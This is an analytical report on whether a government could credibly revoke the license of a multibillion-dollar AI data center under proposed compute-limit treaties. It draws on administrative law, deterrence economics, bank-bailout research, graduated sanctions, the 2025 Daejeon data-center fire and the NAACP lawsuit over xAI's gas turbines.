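# Would a regulator revoke the license of a data center worth tens of billions of dollars?

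## What a data center license is, and what revoking it would involve

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that people use over a network. Companies use AI data centers, which hold mostly specialized chips, to build AI models (training) and to run finished models for users (serving, or inference). The largest AI data centers now cost tens of billions of dollars each.

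Under some proposals for limiting AI development, a government would cap the number of AI chips that anyone may keep in one place. It would allow larger clusters only in facilities that it has licensed, or at least registered, and that inspectors monitor. Operators that broke the rules would face penalties. The heaviest would be losing their license, which would permanently end their legal permission to operate the facility. No country is known to run such a regime as of late 2026, so evidence on how regulators would enforce one has to come from related cases.

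### Why the proposals count chips

Most people who want to limit dangerous AI would rather limit what models can do than how much hardware goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Limiting chips is a workable substitute because they are expensive, few companies make them, and a leading model takes thousands of them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a draft treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American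 and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would immediately rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely hit the cap. If Anyone Builds It, a website with an annotated draft of a closely related treaty, explains the number by noting that 16 H100s running well would reach the 10^22 threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore do some training that ought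 to be reported, but banned training would be impractical on them.

The largest sites have far more computing power. Oracle's data center in Abilene, Texas, holds the equivalent of about a million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites. If one training run could use all of them equally well, it would pass the 10^24 limit in about 15 minutes.

The MIRI draft would impose continuing duties on operators of declared facilities. Governments would have 120 days to hand over a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Nobody could move chips without 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors would have physical access. The notes on the related treaty still allow companies to keep large data centers where they are and use them for older models or work unrelated to AI.

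Scher and colleagues discuss declared facilities more than licenses, and much of their enforcement chapter is about pressure on states. Each government would still have to bind its own companies, and a license is an ordinary way to do that. Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is closer to a license in the strict sense. It would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and it would sanction developers and data centers that take part in unauthorized runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing schemes and fines for data centers among the tools for a global pause.

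Microsoft's May 2023 white paper *Governing AI* proposed that governments license the operators of data centers used to test or deploy highly capable models. Operators would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly for compliance with export controls.

### The licensee

Three sites illustrate who would hold such a license. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, had 1,037 MW. Abilene, where Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it, had 824 MW. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to these figures. Epoch works from satellite images and permits, and estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values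 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing equipment at each. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects sites built on Nvidia's newer, more expensive Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in August of "$50 billion data centers", as SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reported. $40 to $50 billion seems a reasonable estimate for a one-gigawatt data center in 2026. About two-thirds of that would buy computing hardware, if Epoch AI's November 2025 estimate of the split still holds.

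Most of the yearly cost of such a site continues whether or not the machines run. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Epoch estimates that electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion, though Foxconn estimates the power bill at $1.3 billion. An operator ordered to close would save the power bill and some maintenance but would still bear the other costs.

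Revenue is harder to estimate because it depends on whose revenue one counts. A company that rents out computing power might take in $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt at ordinary prices, based on a remark about what compute costs its buyers, quoted by the investor Tunguz (2026) in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*. Some 2026 contracts pay far more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to contract language quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*. If each chip draws as much power as those Oracle recently added at Abilene, the price is close to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Scarcity probably explains much of the gap, since Nvidia expects to be short of supply at least through its fiscal year 2028. The AI developer that rents the machines pays for them out of its own revenue, which the speaker quoted by Tunguz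 put at up to $50 million per megawatt for Anthropic, or $50 billion per gigawatt.

Ownership of these sites is rarely simple. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists six partners and developers at Abilene: OpenAI, Oracle, the developers Lancium and Crusoe, and the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Lockwood's list of AI data centers records that when OpenAI and Oracle gave up six further buildings planned there, Microsoft arranged with Crusoe to lease them, along with 700 MW of capacity. Landlords and lenders are involved as well as tenants. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's, the credit rating agency, had counted about $662 billion in data center leases that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet had signed but that had not yet begun. None of it was yet on their balance sheets.

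If the government licenses the whole campus at Abilene, a violation by OpenAI could close Microsoft's buildings too. If it licenses each company that runs chips there, it can punish the violator more precisely, but it has to monitor several licensees on the same site. If it licenses the landlord, the penalty would fall on a firm that may not know what its tenants are training.

### Training, serving and general cloud use

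The harm a closure does to outsiders depends mainly on what the chips were doing. If a site only trains models, closing it delays a future product. The developer and its investors lose a great deal, but no existing service stops. If the site serves models, users lose access unless the developer can find spare capacity elsewhere, which is hard while chips are scarce. If the site also hosts general cloud customers, closing it could disrupt organizations that have no part in the AI work, such as a hospital that keeps its records there or a retailer that processes payments there.

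In 2023, Microsoft's white paper described developing models and serving them to users as fairly separate. OpenAI had developed its GPT models on a purpose-built supercomputer in Iowa, while Microsoft served GPT-4 from data centers in several countries, which did not need the same specialized equipment. A regulator could in principle have closed the Iowa supercomputer without shutting down ChatGPT.

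SpaceX told investors in its May 2026 prospectus that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to an October filing by Anthropic cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). If SpaceXAI trained a forbidden model at Colossus 2, revoking the site's license would also cut off Anthropic, which had done nothing wrong, and whatever Anthropic's customers were running on the machines.

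In discussing whether to keep data centers away from cities, the notes on *If Anyone Builds It* say that governments could probably shut the sites down "without much collateral damage". This is plausible for the surrounding neighborhood, but it leaves out the sites' customers. Under the treaty drafts, governments would try to avoid housing AI chips alongside ordinary computers. That clause is meant to make inspection easier, but a site built that way would also have few general cloud customers to protect. The same notes acknowledge that mixed sites are common today and that separating them might not be worthwhile.

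### The legal steps in the United States

Before any federal agency could revoke a data center license, Congress would have to pass a statute that creates the license, names the regulator and gives it the power to revoke. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions, an agency may impose only the sanctions that a statute authorizes. The Act's general rules would apply to a revocation unless Congress wrote special procedures into the new statute.

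Under section 558(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, before revoking a license, an agency must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action and then give it an opportunity "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". An operator that had trained an oversized model could stop the run, perhaps delete the result, and argue that it now complies. This opportunity can be brief. *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, an ATF rule for businesses that handle explosives, gives a licensee 15 days to respond to the notice.

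The agency may skip the warning if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Either exception could easily apply to a company that hid a banned training run. But the exceptions cover only what must happen before the agency opens proceedings. As the section is worded, the agency must still hold whatever hearing the law requires.

If the statute calls for a formal hearing, the company can present evidence, propose its own findings and object to a draft decision. The agency must then give findings and reasons on every material issue of fact and law. While the case is open, interested people outside the agency may not privately discuss its merits with the officials who will decide it. That rule would probably apply to investors and large customers as well as the operator, though all of them could still lobby Congress. A contested hearing over a site of this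 size would likely take many months, after which the agency would issue a revocation order.

The operator could then go to court. Judges reviewing an agency's order ask whether it was lawful, reasoned and supported by the evidence, and under section 705 of the same title they may postpone the order's effect while they decide. Before granting such a stay, federal courts usually consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how a stay would affect others, and whether a stay would serve the public interest. The operator could cite its customers' dependence on the site under the last two factors. If the court granted a stay, the data center could keep running until the litigation ended.

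Revocation is easy to confuse with three other actions that also stop a facility or threaten to:

- A suspension halts all or part of the operation for a time, and ends when the licensee meets stated conditions. Section 558(c) requires the same warning for it as for revocation, with the same exceptions.
- A refusal to renew lets the permission run out. This sounds gentler and quicker than revocation, but an operator that applies for renewal on time keeps its license until the agency has finally decided, so the site would run on in the meantime (unless its chips were built to stop working when a permission lapsed).
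- An emergency order takes effect at once, before a full hearing, to deal with an immediate danger. The agency needs statutory authority for it, and would normally have to follow it with an ordinary proceeding if it wanted the closure to last.

In all four cases the company still owns its buildings and chips, and taking them would be a separate step. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use eminent domain to gather chips into declared sites, for which the Constitution requires compensation. After a revocation the owner could try to sell the hardware to another licensee, but under Scher and colleagues' draft the coalition would have to approve the move.

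A determined agency could probably complete every stage before the revocation order, and a well-written statute would make that easier. The order would be harder to issue, because an official would have to stop the use of a $40 to $50 billion site on which other companies' products may depend. An operator that doubts anyone would sign the order has less reason to take the first notice seriously.

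## When a threat to close a facility is believed

Economists and legal scholars have long studied penalties that an official might hesitate to impose, mostly in banking, pollution control and workplace safety. Their work gives a fairly simple way to judge which threats a company would take seriously.

### The regulator's choice after a violation

Before any violation, a regulator loses almost nothing by threatening to close a data center, because if the threat works, every company complies and no site closes. If a company violates the rules anyway and inspectors find out, the regulator has to decide whether to close the site. By then the threat has failed to prevent the violation, and closing the site will not undo it.

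Closure can still avert future harm, and it can show other licensees that the regulator means what it says. Against those benefits the regulator has to set the collateral harm to customers and workers, any compensation a court might award, and the political cost. It will close the site only if:

harm averted + value of a reputation for toughness > collateral harm + compensation + political cost

The harm averted is probably smaller than it sounds, because it includes only the harm that closure would prevent and the best milder remedy would not. Suppose a company has trained a forbidden model. If the regulator can make the company delete it and can keep inspectors in the building, closure prevents only the harm those measures would miss. If the company has already copied the model to another site, closing this one does nothing about the copy. The case for closure is strongest when the regulator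 no longer trusts the operator to obey any milder order.

The value of a regulator's reputation for carrying out threats depends on how many firms are watching and how closely. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 book on regulation, cites Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. Bowles concluded that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was credible. These figures were his impression, not measurements. In an economy with thousands of firms, punishing one could therefore influence many others. A regulator with half a dozen licensees has fewer firms to influence, though all of them would be paying close attention. The official who signs a closure order also suffers the political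 damage immediately, while much of the benefit to the agency's reputation may go to successors.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when the government announces it but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic account, and one of its examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the expense, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

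Their general argument uses two periods. The government makes decisions π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The public bases x₁ partly on what it expects π₂ to be. An official who waits until the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses the π₂ that gives the best result from there. A planner choosing both π₁ and π₂ at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁. Kydland and Prescott show that the two approaches agree only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if changes in x₁ make no difference to society. In licensing, π₂ is the regulator's decision whether to close the site, and x₁ is the company's decision whether to commit a violation. The only purpose of the threat is to influence x₁, but an official who decides each case on its merits ignores that influence.

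This can happen even if the official is neither timid nor shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the entire future and still gets a worse result than a policymaker bound by a rule, which is why they recommend rules. Patents show how a rule can work. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everybody copy it, but few people propose canceling patents case by case, because inventors would expect this and invent less.

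Congress could likewise make revocation mandatory for certain violations. That would probably help, but Congress can amend a statute when a large employer is about to close, and the people who apply a severe rule often find ways around it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite criminal justice research which found that where rape carries the death penalty, juries that consider this excessive do not convict, and where drunk driving carries mandatory imprisonment, many police officers decline to make arrests. An inspector who knew that a finding of "unreported training run" would close a $40 billion site might well record a paperwork error instead.

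A data center also resembles the flood plain in that its operator makes the site harder to close with each new customer who would suffer from the closure. The operator may take on customers purely for the revenue, as a builder puts up houses to sell them, but the regulator faces the same difficulty whatever the motive.

### The operator's calculation

Whether a threat deters depends on what the operator expects. A simple version of the condition is that the operator complies if:

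d × [q × L + (1 − q) × F] ≥ G

Here d is the chance that inspectors detect the violation, and q is the chance that the regulator then closes the site. L is the operator's loss if the site closes, F is the cost of the fine or other milder penalty the regulator imposes instead, and G is the operator's gain from violating. The term in square brackets is the average penalty for an operator that inspectors have caught.

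The condition makes the simplifying assumption that the company cares only about expected profit. Braithwaite and his colleagues spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections of nursing homes, mines and drug companies. They often saw businesses do costly things merely because the law required them, even where the risk of punishment was close to zero. An executive who would lose a career along with the site might also give a small chance of closure more weight than a calculation of expected profit would. The condition is most useful for companies that would break the rules when doing so is profitable, which are the ones a regulator has most reason to worry about.

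An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on q. Suppose that inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation (d = 0.5) and that the regulator imposes no fine if it decides against closure (F = 0). Closure would cost the operator $10 billion. That is well below the price of a one-gigawatt data center, because the owner would keep the chips and could sell or reuse many of them. If the operator sees a 1 percent chance that the regulator would go through with it, the expected cost of violating is:

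0.5 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $50 million

Now suppose that the regulator threatens a growth cap instead, like the one that held down the bank Wells Fargo. The operator could keep running its machines but could not add any until it complied. Say that this would cost it $1 billion, and that it sees an 80 percent chance of the regulator imposing the cap. The expected cost is:

0.5 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $400 million

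The cap is a tenth as severe as closure but deters eight times as much. A company that stood to gain $200 million from a violation would comply if it faced the cap, but not if it faced only the threat of closure.

At q = 0.08, the two threats have the same expected cost, $400 million. Above that, closure is the stronger threat. With these inputs, the regulator would have to persuade the operator that the chance of closure was more than 8%, but not that closure was likely.

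A regulator could also threaten both penalties, closing the site in rare cases and otherwise seeking a penalty at the cap. The fallback F is then 80 percent of $1 billion, or $800 million, and the expected cost of violating is $446 million, with $50 million from closure and $396 million from the fallback. If the operator doubts that closure will happen, most of the deterrence has to come from the fallback.

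Better inspection raises d, which strengthens every threat in the same proportion. But a threat that companies don't believe stays weak even if detection is certain. In the example, the expected penalty from the closure threat would then be only $100 million. Some violations might also be so profitable that no penalty after the fact would be enough to deter them. Suppose a banned training run would put a company far ahead of its rivals and was worth $6 billion to it. A 50 percent chance of detection followed by certain closure would be an expected penalty of only $5 billion. For violations like that, a regulator would have to stop the run before it finished.

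A bigger licensee can also face a weaker threat, because L and q tend to move in opposite directions. A site with many paying customers is worth more to its owner, which raises L, but those customers also make a regulator more hesitant to close it, which lowers q. If an operator doubled the size of its site, and this doubled L but cut q to a third, the expected cost of closure would fall by a third.

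### Few licensees, doing the same things

The regulator would have a harder time dealing with several licensees that broke the same rule together than with a single violator. Research on bank rescues explains why licensees might do this.

Healthy banks can buy a single failed competitor and take over its customers, but when many banks fail together, too few healthy ones remain to buy them. Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Too many to fail* shows that the regulator then finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks, even though it would have let any one of them fail alone. Banks that foresee this have a reason to take the same risks as each other, because the state will rescue them only if many fail together.

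*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In its model, banks choose how much to borrow short-term to fund longer-term investments, which is profitable until lenders stop renewing the loans. A central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy and does about the same harm however many banks need help. Cutting rates is not worthwhile for a few reckless banks, but the central bank has little choice if nearly all banks have been reckless. The paper therefore concludes that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles", because each bank gains more from taking risks when the others take them too.

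AI developers could end up in the same position. Suppose four companies hold most of the licensed computing power and all four have been running experiments somewhat above the legal limit. The regulator could close one site despite the disruption, but closing all four would take most AI services offline, so it would probably raise the limit or grant an amnesty instead. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would want to keep up with them, and it would also have less reason to fear punishment for cheating itself.

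The comparison with bank rescues is imperfect. Banks usually fail because their bets went wrong, while a licensing violation is something a company does. Rescuing a bank also costs the treasury money, while overlooking a violation costs it nothing at the time. Both differences seem to make leniency easier for a data center regulator than for a central bank.

One response is to keep each licensee small. Macey and Holdcroft, in *Failure Is an Option*, argue that politicians facing frightened voters will always rescue banks they consider too big to fail, so a government should limit the size of banks while they are still healthy. In Farhi and Tirole's model, limiting their size would achieve nothing, because ten small banks that make the same bet need rescuing as much as one large bank. Dávila and Walther (2017), in *Does Size Matter?*, find that size has a separate effect. A large bank knows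 that its borrowing will influence the size of any rescue, so it borrows more than a small bank would. Small banks then borrow more too, because a bigger rescue has become more likely. In their model, fitted to US data, raising the five largest banks' share of assets from 50 to 70 percent raises debt across the system from 90.1 to 93.6 percent of assets.

If the same holds for data centers, splitting one large licensee into several would help somewhat, mainly because no single company could make itself indispensable. The treaty drafts would instead concentrate computing in fewer, larger declared sites, which would be easier to inspect but harder to close.

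Philippon and Wang (2021), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that a government cannot let most of its large banks fail in a crisis, but argue that it can still choose which ones to support. They propose a kind of tournament in which the best performers receive support and the worst do not. Every bank then tries to stay out of the bottom group, even though they all know that the system as a whole will survive. A data center regulator could similarly announce that if several licensees broke a rule, it would close only the worst offender.

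The tournament works well when one bank can readily take over another's business. Otherwise, each bank knows that its failure would be expensive for everyone, so the threat is less believable. AI chips are scarce in late 2026, so the remaining operators might have little room for a closed site's customers. The tournament would work better for a regulator when operators have spare capacity.

### Penalties that rise in steps

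The growth cap in the example deterred the operator more than the threat of closure did because the operator expected the regulator to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite built a general theory of enforcement around this point. They picture an agency's sanctions as a pyramid, with the most common at the bottom. In their example, the agency first tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil fines, then brings a criminal prosecution. It then shuts the company down temporarily or suspends its license, and finally revokes the license permanently. An agency following the theory moves up the pyramid when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company reforms.

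Ayres and Braithwaite's case against relying on revocation alone is close to the commitment problem. Agencies often have no effective power except to withdraw or suspend a license, and the two observe that using it, for instance to take a television station off the air, is usually "politically impossible and morally unacceptable". Companies know this, so they give the agency's requests little weight. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no ordinary army, which may be easier to push around than a country with a range of limited responses.

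A diagram in the chapter shows five offenses of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law with only two punishments, which the public considers right for C and D. The agency cannot punish A or B without seeming cruel, so those offenses go unpunished. It can punish E, but too lightly, so a bold enough company will find E profitable. Adding milder and harsher punishments closes these gaps. For data centers, a late chip register might be an A and a concealed training run an E.

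Rising penalties also remove the incentive to stall, because the penalty grows the longer a company delays. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that companies often do better by stalling than by complying, even when complying is cheap, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions from the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite still want regulators to have revocation as a last step, because some owners would rather lose their business than obey, and fines won't stop them. Without a severe last step, companies also have less reason to cooperate with the milder ones. A survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies provides some evidence for this. It found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a central bank that could take over other banks, a broadcasting tribunal that could revoke licenses, and oil and gas regulators that could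 halt production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". This evidence is hard to interpret, though, because companies may have complied out of fear of these powers, or the agencies may have been unwilling to use them whatever companies did.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides better evidence that rising penalties work. It studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act. Ordinary violators face more inspections and higher fines than plants in compliance, and "high priority violators" face more still. For example, a Texas oil refinery leaked benzene in 2011 and became a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to an earlier one, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and returned to normal status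 in 2013.

The study's data covered nearly every plant in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, in over 2.3 million quarterly observations. Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment or put up with the extra scrutiny. They used plants' actual choices to estimate how much owners wanted to avoid the investments, the fines and the high priority label. In the 2019 draft, the owner of a typical plant disliked being a high priority violator as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, on top of any real fines. They then used the model to simulate what plants would do under other enforcement rules.

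If the EPA fined all violators alike instead of escalating fines, and collected the same total, damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To hold damage steady without escalation, it would have to raise fines by 519 percent. Escalation reduces pollution substantially with few penalties because most plants clean up before the fines get large. According to the draft, escalating fines even more steeply for high priority violators would have had little further effect on pollution.

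These results come from simulations rather than an experiment, and they assume that plants would respond to unfamiliar rules as they did to familiar ones. The setting also differs from data center licensing in important ways, since the EPA deals repeatedly with a very large number of plants and was not threatening to close any of them in this study. The findings are good evidence for having several usable penalties, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would believe a threat to impose a final penalty that costs billions of dollars.

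The main criticism of the pyramid concerns catastrophic risks. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) notes that where a violation could be disastrous, a regulator may have to go straight to severe sanctions instead of starting with persuasion and working upward. This concern applies with some force to AI, because people who propose licensing data centers mostly do so because they think a single training run could be dangerous, and a warning letter would not stop that run.

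Ayres and Braithwaite partly anticipate this. They concede that persuasion will fail against a company determined to maximize profit in a one-time encounter. A developer that expected one banned run to give it a lasting lead would be close to that case. They also say that their sample pyramid of sanctions would not suit banking, and that each field needs its own sanctions. Banking is probably the industry most like a handful of very large data centers.

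The criticism seems right about where a regulator should begin, but revocation is still not the only serious penalty. An agency that discovered a banned run could halt it the same day and let the site go on serving existing models. Halting the run is severe but does little collateral harm, so an operator has good reason to expect it. With the danger contained, the agency could then decide on fines, a growth cap or revocation. It would base the first penalty on the seriousness of the violation and escalate depending on how the operator responded.

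Baldwin and Black also object that an agency that has punished a company may find it hard to return to friendly persuasion, and that many companies respond more to competition and to the habits of their industry than to anything a regulator does. The second objection is a real concern in a race between AI developers. It corresponds to a large G in the compliance condition, which rising penalties can offset only if the highest penalties are large and likely enough.

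### What happens when a data center stops

Collateral harm does most to hold q down, and cases in which large data centers stopped working give some idea of its size.

The most informative case is a fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025. The center belonged to the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for ministries and local governments. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that staff shut down 551 others to protect them from the heat. Officials later raised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The main public portal for government services and the national system for reporting infectious diseases both went down.

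Recovery was slow. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reported that staff had restored 73 systems after three days. They had concentrated on essential systems, and 20 of the 36 top-grade services were running again. By October 9 they had restored 27 percent of all systems. The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored* reported that 357 of 709 systems were back after three weeks, with about nine top-grade systems still down. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported about 450 restored by October 23, nearly four weeks after the fire.

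The fire explains only part of the delay, because at least 256 of the 352 systems still down after three weeks were not among those it had destroyed. The government mostly had copies of its data but lacked servers to run its systems on. BEST Magazine reports that only one of the 96 destroyed systems had no backup, a storage drive holding 858 terabytes of officials' files. But none of the 96 had standby servers ready to take over, and few systems anywhere on the site did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Customers of a closed AI data center could be in the same position if every other site was full.

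Two other incidents provide less evidence. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in northern Virginia in October 2025 disrupted companies in many countries, but a software fault caused it without damaging the machines, and most services were back within a day. It shows how widely a failure in one place can spread, but very little about the effects of losing a site permanently. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The article is about the risks of investing in the region and does not specify which services failed or for how long.

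The Daejeon figures allow a rough estimate of what customers would lose if a one-gigawatt site closed. If recovery was steady between the reported dates, the average system was down for about 18 of the first 27 days. Renting a one-gigawatt site's computing power for 18 days costs $0.5 to $0.7 billion at the ordinary prices given earlier, $10 to $15 billion a year, and about $2.5 billion at the much higher scarcity price in Google's contract with SpaceX. Customers would presumably lose more than the rental price, since their own businesses run on that computing power. If they lost three times as much, which is only a guess, the harm would be about $1.5 to $2.2 billion at ordinary prices and $7.4 billion at the scarcity price. All of these figures would be higher if customers took longer to find replacement capacity.

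A regulator might accept harm on that scale if it believed a concealed training run put millions of lives at risk, but it would be unlikely to do so to punish a late report. Operators can make the same comparison, so they would probably believe a threat of closure for the worst violations and doubt it for the rest.

A planned closure should do less damage than a fire. Officials in Daejeon had no warning, while a regulator could set a date months ahead and give customers time to copy their data and move while the machines were still running. It could stop training at once and end serving last. The equipment would survive, so the regulator could switch it back on if a hospital or a bank turned out to depend on it.

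A planned closure is worse in other respects. Daejeon's systems were coming back, some with help from a sister center in Daegu, whereas revocation permanently removes the site's capacity unless another licensee buys the chips. Notice also gives the operator time to lobby, and a reason to, since the regulator could reverse the closure.

The treaty notes' remark about collateral damage, quoted earlier, concerned a site's neighbors. But people across South Korea lost services in the Daejeon outage, and moving the building to the countryside would not have helped them.

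A license could require the operator to prepare for closure by keeping customers' data in a form they can move and arranging standby capacity at another company's site. These preparations would reduce the collateral harm and so make the regulator more likely to act. If they raised q in the earlier example from 1 percent to 10 percent, the expected cost of closure would rise from $50 million to $500 million, more than the expected cost of the growth cap.

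## The lawsuit over gas turbines at xAI's data center in Mississippi

In 2026 a civil rights group asked a federal judge to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, one of the world's largest AI data centers. The dispute is over air permits, not limits on AI training, but the judge has to decide whether to enforce the law against a site that the military and other companies rely on. A regulator would face much the same decision before closing a licensed data center. The case also shows how the federal government reacted when the group tried to stop such a site.

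### How the turbines came to run without permits

The court papers use the name xAI for what is now SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that owns Colossus 2 in Memphis and develops the Grok models. Getting enough power from the grid can take years, so some developers supply their own, as law professor Coleman (2026) explains in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*. xAI did this with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis.

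The Clean Air Act normally requires a permit before anyone builds a large source of air pollution. Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards, and federal courts can enforce the plan once the EPA has approved it. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that its turbines would be exempt. The agency considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

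The NAACP, a civil rights organization with members living near the plant, disagreed. The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue polluters through citizen suits. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued on April 14. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, require better pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case went on. Either order to stop the turbines would be a suspension rather than a revocation, since xAI could restart them once it had permits.

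xAI kept adding turbines while the dispute ran. It had 18 in the summer of 2025, according to Mississippi Today reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). In its February notice the NAACP counted 27. Its lawyers counted six more by the day they sued, as Bloomberg Government reported in *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas*, and 57 in total by mid-May, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit over xAI's gas*. In July xAI agreed with the state to remove all of its temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*.

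Most of the conflicting figures in the press are therefore counts from different dates. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) says TechCrunch quoted a figure of at least 35. That figure probably refers to turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. Mississippi has also issued permits for 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, which the lawsuit does not cover.

xAI more than doubled its number of turbines after the NAACP warned it of a lawsuit. An operator that saw little chance of a shutdown might well do this, and each new turbine made a shutdown more disruptive. But xAI had a state agency's written assurance that it was acting legally, and it may simply have believed the agency. The assurance was open to doubt. The EPA had ruled that turbines of this kind need permits before they run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't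 Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of two legal groups representing the NAACP.

### The government's case for leaving the turbines on

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it over the NAACP's objection. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) relies on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". According to Stanley, Grok is one of only four proprietary, state-of-the-art models that can support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical missions on Secret and Top Secret networks. He said that in Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran, Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

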